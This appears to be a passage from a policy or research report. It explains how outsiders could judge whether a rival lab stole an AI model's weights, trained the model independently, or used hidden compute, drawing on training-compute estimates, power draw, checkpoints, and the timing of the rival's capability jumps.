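Outsiders who cannot test a model's weights or answers can still estimate whether the rival could have trained it. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter the model uses. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training required about 3.3 million billion billion operations. To finish in the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported, each chip would have had to run at about a third of its rated speed for 16-bit calculations, which is normal for a well-run project. DeepSeek's figure is therefore physically plausible, but this does not show where its training data came from.

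Electricity use is a useful check only for larger projects. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips needed about 3 megawatts, too little to stand out in satellite images. Training a model with a hundred times as much computation would take about 130,000 similar chips running for three months and drawing about 180 megawatts. That would be hard to hide at one site, but a rival could rent chips abroad or spread the work across several data centers.

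As in the earlier example, a shortage of known chips would not show which explanation is right. Similarly, job advertisements and research papers can show whether a laboratory employs people who have trained large models, but not whether those people trained this one.

A developer that works independently has usually built earlier models, because developers try ideas on small models before they pay for a large one. Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), cites several earlier Pangu models. These show that Huawei had experience building models, but not that this model's weights were its own. Chen and colleagues found that models of different sizes from one series tend to resemble each other, so an observer could also compare a rival's new model with its earlier ones.

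An accused laboratory could offer stronger evidence of independence by releasing copies of the weights saved throughout training, including the random values it started from. Outsiders could then check whether the final model descends from the first copy. Failure to release them is only weak evidence of theft, because a laboratory may be protecting its methods, or may have lawfully built on an open-weight model and have no early copies.

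### Which findings separate the explanations

The table shows how well each finding fits three explanations for a rival's progress. More than one explanation can be true. For instance, a rival could steal a model and run it on hidden chips.

| Finding | Stolen weights | Own skill | Hidden computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights share a random starting point with another company's closed model | Expected | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
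| The answers contain a fingerprint that another company planted in its weights | Expected | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| The laboratory has saved copies from every stage of training | Unlikely | Expected | Expected |
| Outsiders get similar results cheaply with the laboratory's published method | Unlikely | Expected | Possible |
| Investigators find a large undeclared data center running training jobs | Possible | Possible | Expected |
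| The model gets high scores on difficult tests | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The known chips seem too few | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The laboratory will not discuss its training | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The last three findings are the easiest to obtain, but they don't help tell the explanations apart. The first two are the best evidence of theft, but the observer can get them only with help from the company that owns the original model.

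### When the thief keeps the model to itself

If a thief uses a stolen model only internally, outsiders have to look for its effects, such as faster research or more cyberattacks. The same effects could come from a secret model that the rival built itself, an open-weight model, or paid accounts with an American company. Use of a stolen copy would not appear in the owner's customer logs. Running it for a small group of users also takes far fewer chips than training the original did, so counting chips would probably not reveal it.

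Investigators may find code or messages that the rival's model wrote, for example on a computer that the rival's hackers broke into. They could look for habits typical of a known model, but they would have only a few samples and could not ask the model questions. Even a good match might mean only that the rival used the known model through an ordinary paid account, not that it stole a copy.

The timing of the rival's progress could be more informative. A distiller has to wait until a company releases a model, whereas a thief inside the company's network can take one as soon as it is finished. Suppose a company finishes four models over two years, at least a month apart, and releases each of them several months later. If a rival's abilities jump four times in those years, each time within a month after the company finishes a model, the pattern would be hard to explain by chance, because jumps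 at random times would all fall in those months only about once in 1,300 cases. An analyst who compared the rival's jumps with many companies' schedules would find such coincidences more often. Also, only the companies know when they finished models they have not released.
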